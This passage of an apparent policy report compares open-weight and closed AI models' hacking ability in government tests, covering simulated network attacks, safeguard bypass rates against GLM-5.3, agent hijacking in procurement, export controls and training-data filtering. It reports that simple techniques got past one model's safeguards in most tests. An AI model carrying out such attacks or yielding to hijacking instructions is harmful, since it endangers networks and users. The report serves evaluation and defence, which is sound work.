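| Digital Watch, on CAISI's May evaluation | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 5, counting from Mythos 5 |

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 performed similarly on three new simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. On a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos came close. Neither broke into the third network, Zero Energy. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42, and Kimi refused none of AISI's cyber tasks.

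AISI fairly describes the models as comparable, but with only ten attempts each, one could still be considerably better than the other. The networks, like AISI's earlier ranges, had no active human defenders.

Although the gap has stayed steady, the models anyone can download have become much more capable. In July, AISI could not say whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that they have. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more computing power used for post-training, the later stage that builds skills on top of a model's general knowledge. An assessment of an open model can therefore go out of date without anyone building a new model from scratch.

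Anthropic had already warned about GLM-5.3 in September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that the model could build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but outside evidence supports its concern about the model's ability. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though the leading closed models did better.

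### What a late test can still inform

#### Time for defenders

Defenders can use the gap between closed and open models to estimate when attackers will have a given ability without restrictions. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September 2026, so if the gap stays at four to seven months, a comparable open model will appear between January and April 2027. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects the abilities of today's leading closed models to reach open models in 2027.

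Trusted access programmes are useful mainly during this period. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Those discoveries protect people only if maintainers write fixes and users install them before attackers have a similar tool. A hospital that takes three months to install updates would use up most of a four-month lead.

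#### Procurement

Government buyers can use the results to decide which models their staff may run. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys products for federal agencies, to support testing during procurement.

Someone buying a model needs different evidence from someone estimating the risk of attack. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open models it had tested. Hijacking means tricking an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions, so the result matters a great deal to an agency that lets the model read its email. GLM-5.2 also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. That result is less useful for estimating the threat from determined attackers, who can get around an open model's safeguards anyway.

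#### Export policy

American officials want to know whether limits on chip sales are holding Chinese developers back. Repeated tests can show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but not why, since a six-month delay might come from a lack of chips, weaker methods or the timing of a release. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by export controls. If so, Kimi K3's scores would be weak evidence of what a developer can do without them. Moonshot's account of Kimi K3.1 Pro does suggest that access to computing still matters after a company has built its basic model.

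#### Safeguards built in during training

Developers of open models can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Users can't simply remove this protection as they can a classifier. In *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O’Brien, Casper and colleagues from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI tested the idea on language models, using harmless stand-ins for knowledge about biological threats. AISI says the filtering could resist harmful retraining over ten times more effectively than defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance.

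*Deep Ignorance* reports that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most with knowledge that is hard to find.

In its October 2026 work on open-weight protein models, AISI also found filtering effective, but warned that someone with the missing data and enough computing power could restore the ability by retraining the model. The tenfold advantage in language models doesn't contradict this warning, because it compares filtering with defences that users can often undo easily.

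Filtering would probably work less well against cyberattacks. A model needs to understand software flaws to write secure programs, so a developer would struggle to remove the dangerous knowledge without losing the useful part.

Developers can check a filter before they publish the weights, while the result can still change the release. They should retrain a copy of the model on the kind of material an attacker might collect, give it a search tool and repeat the capability tests, because a low score on the original model would be weak evidence of what it could do after users modify it.
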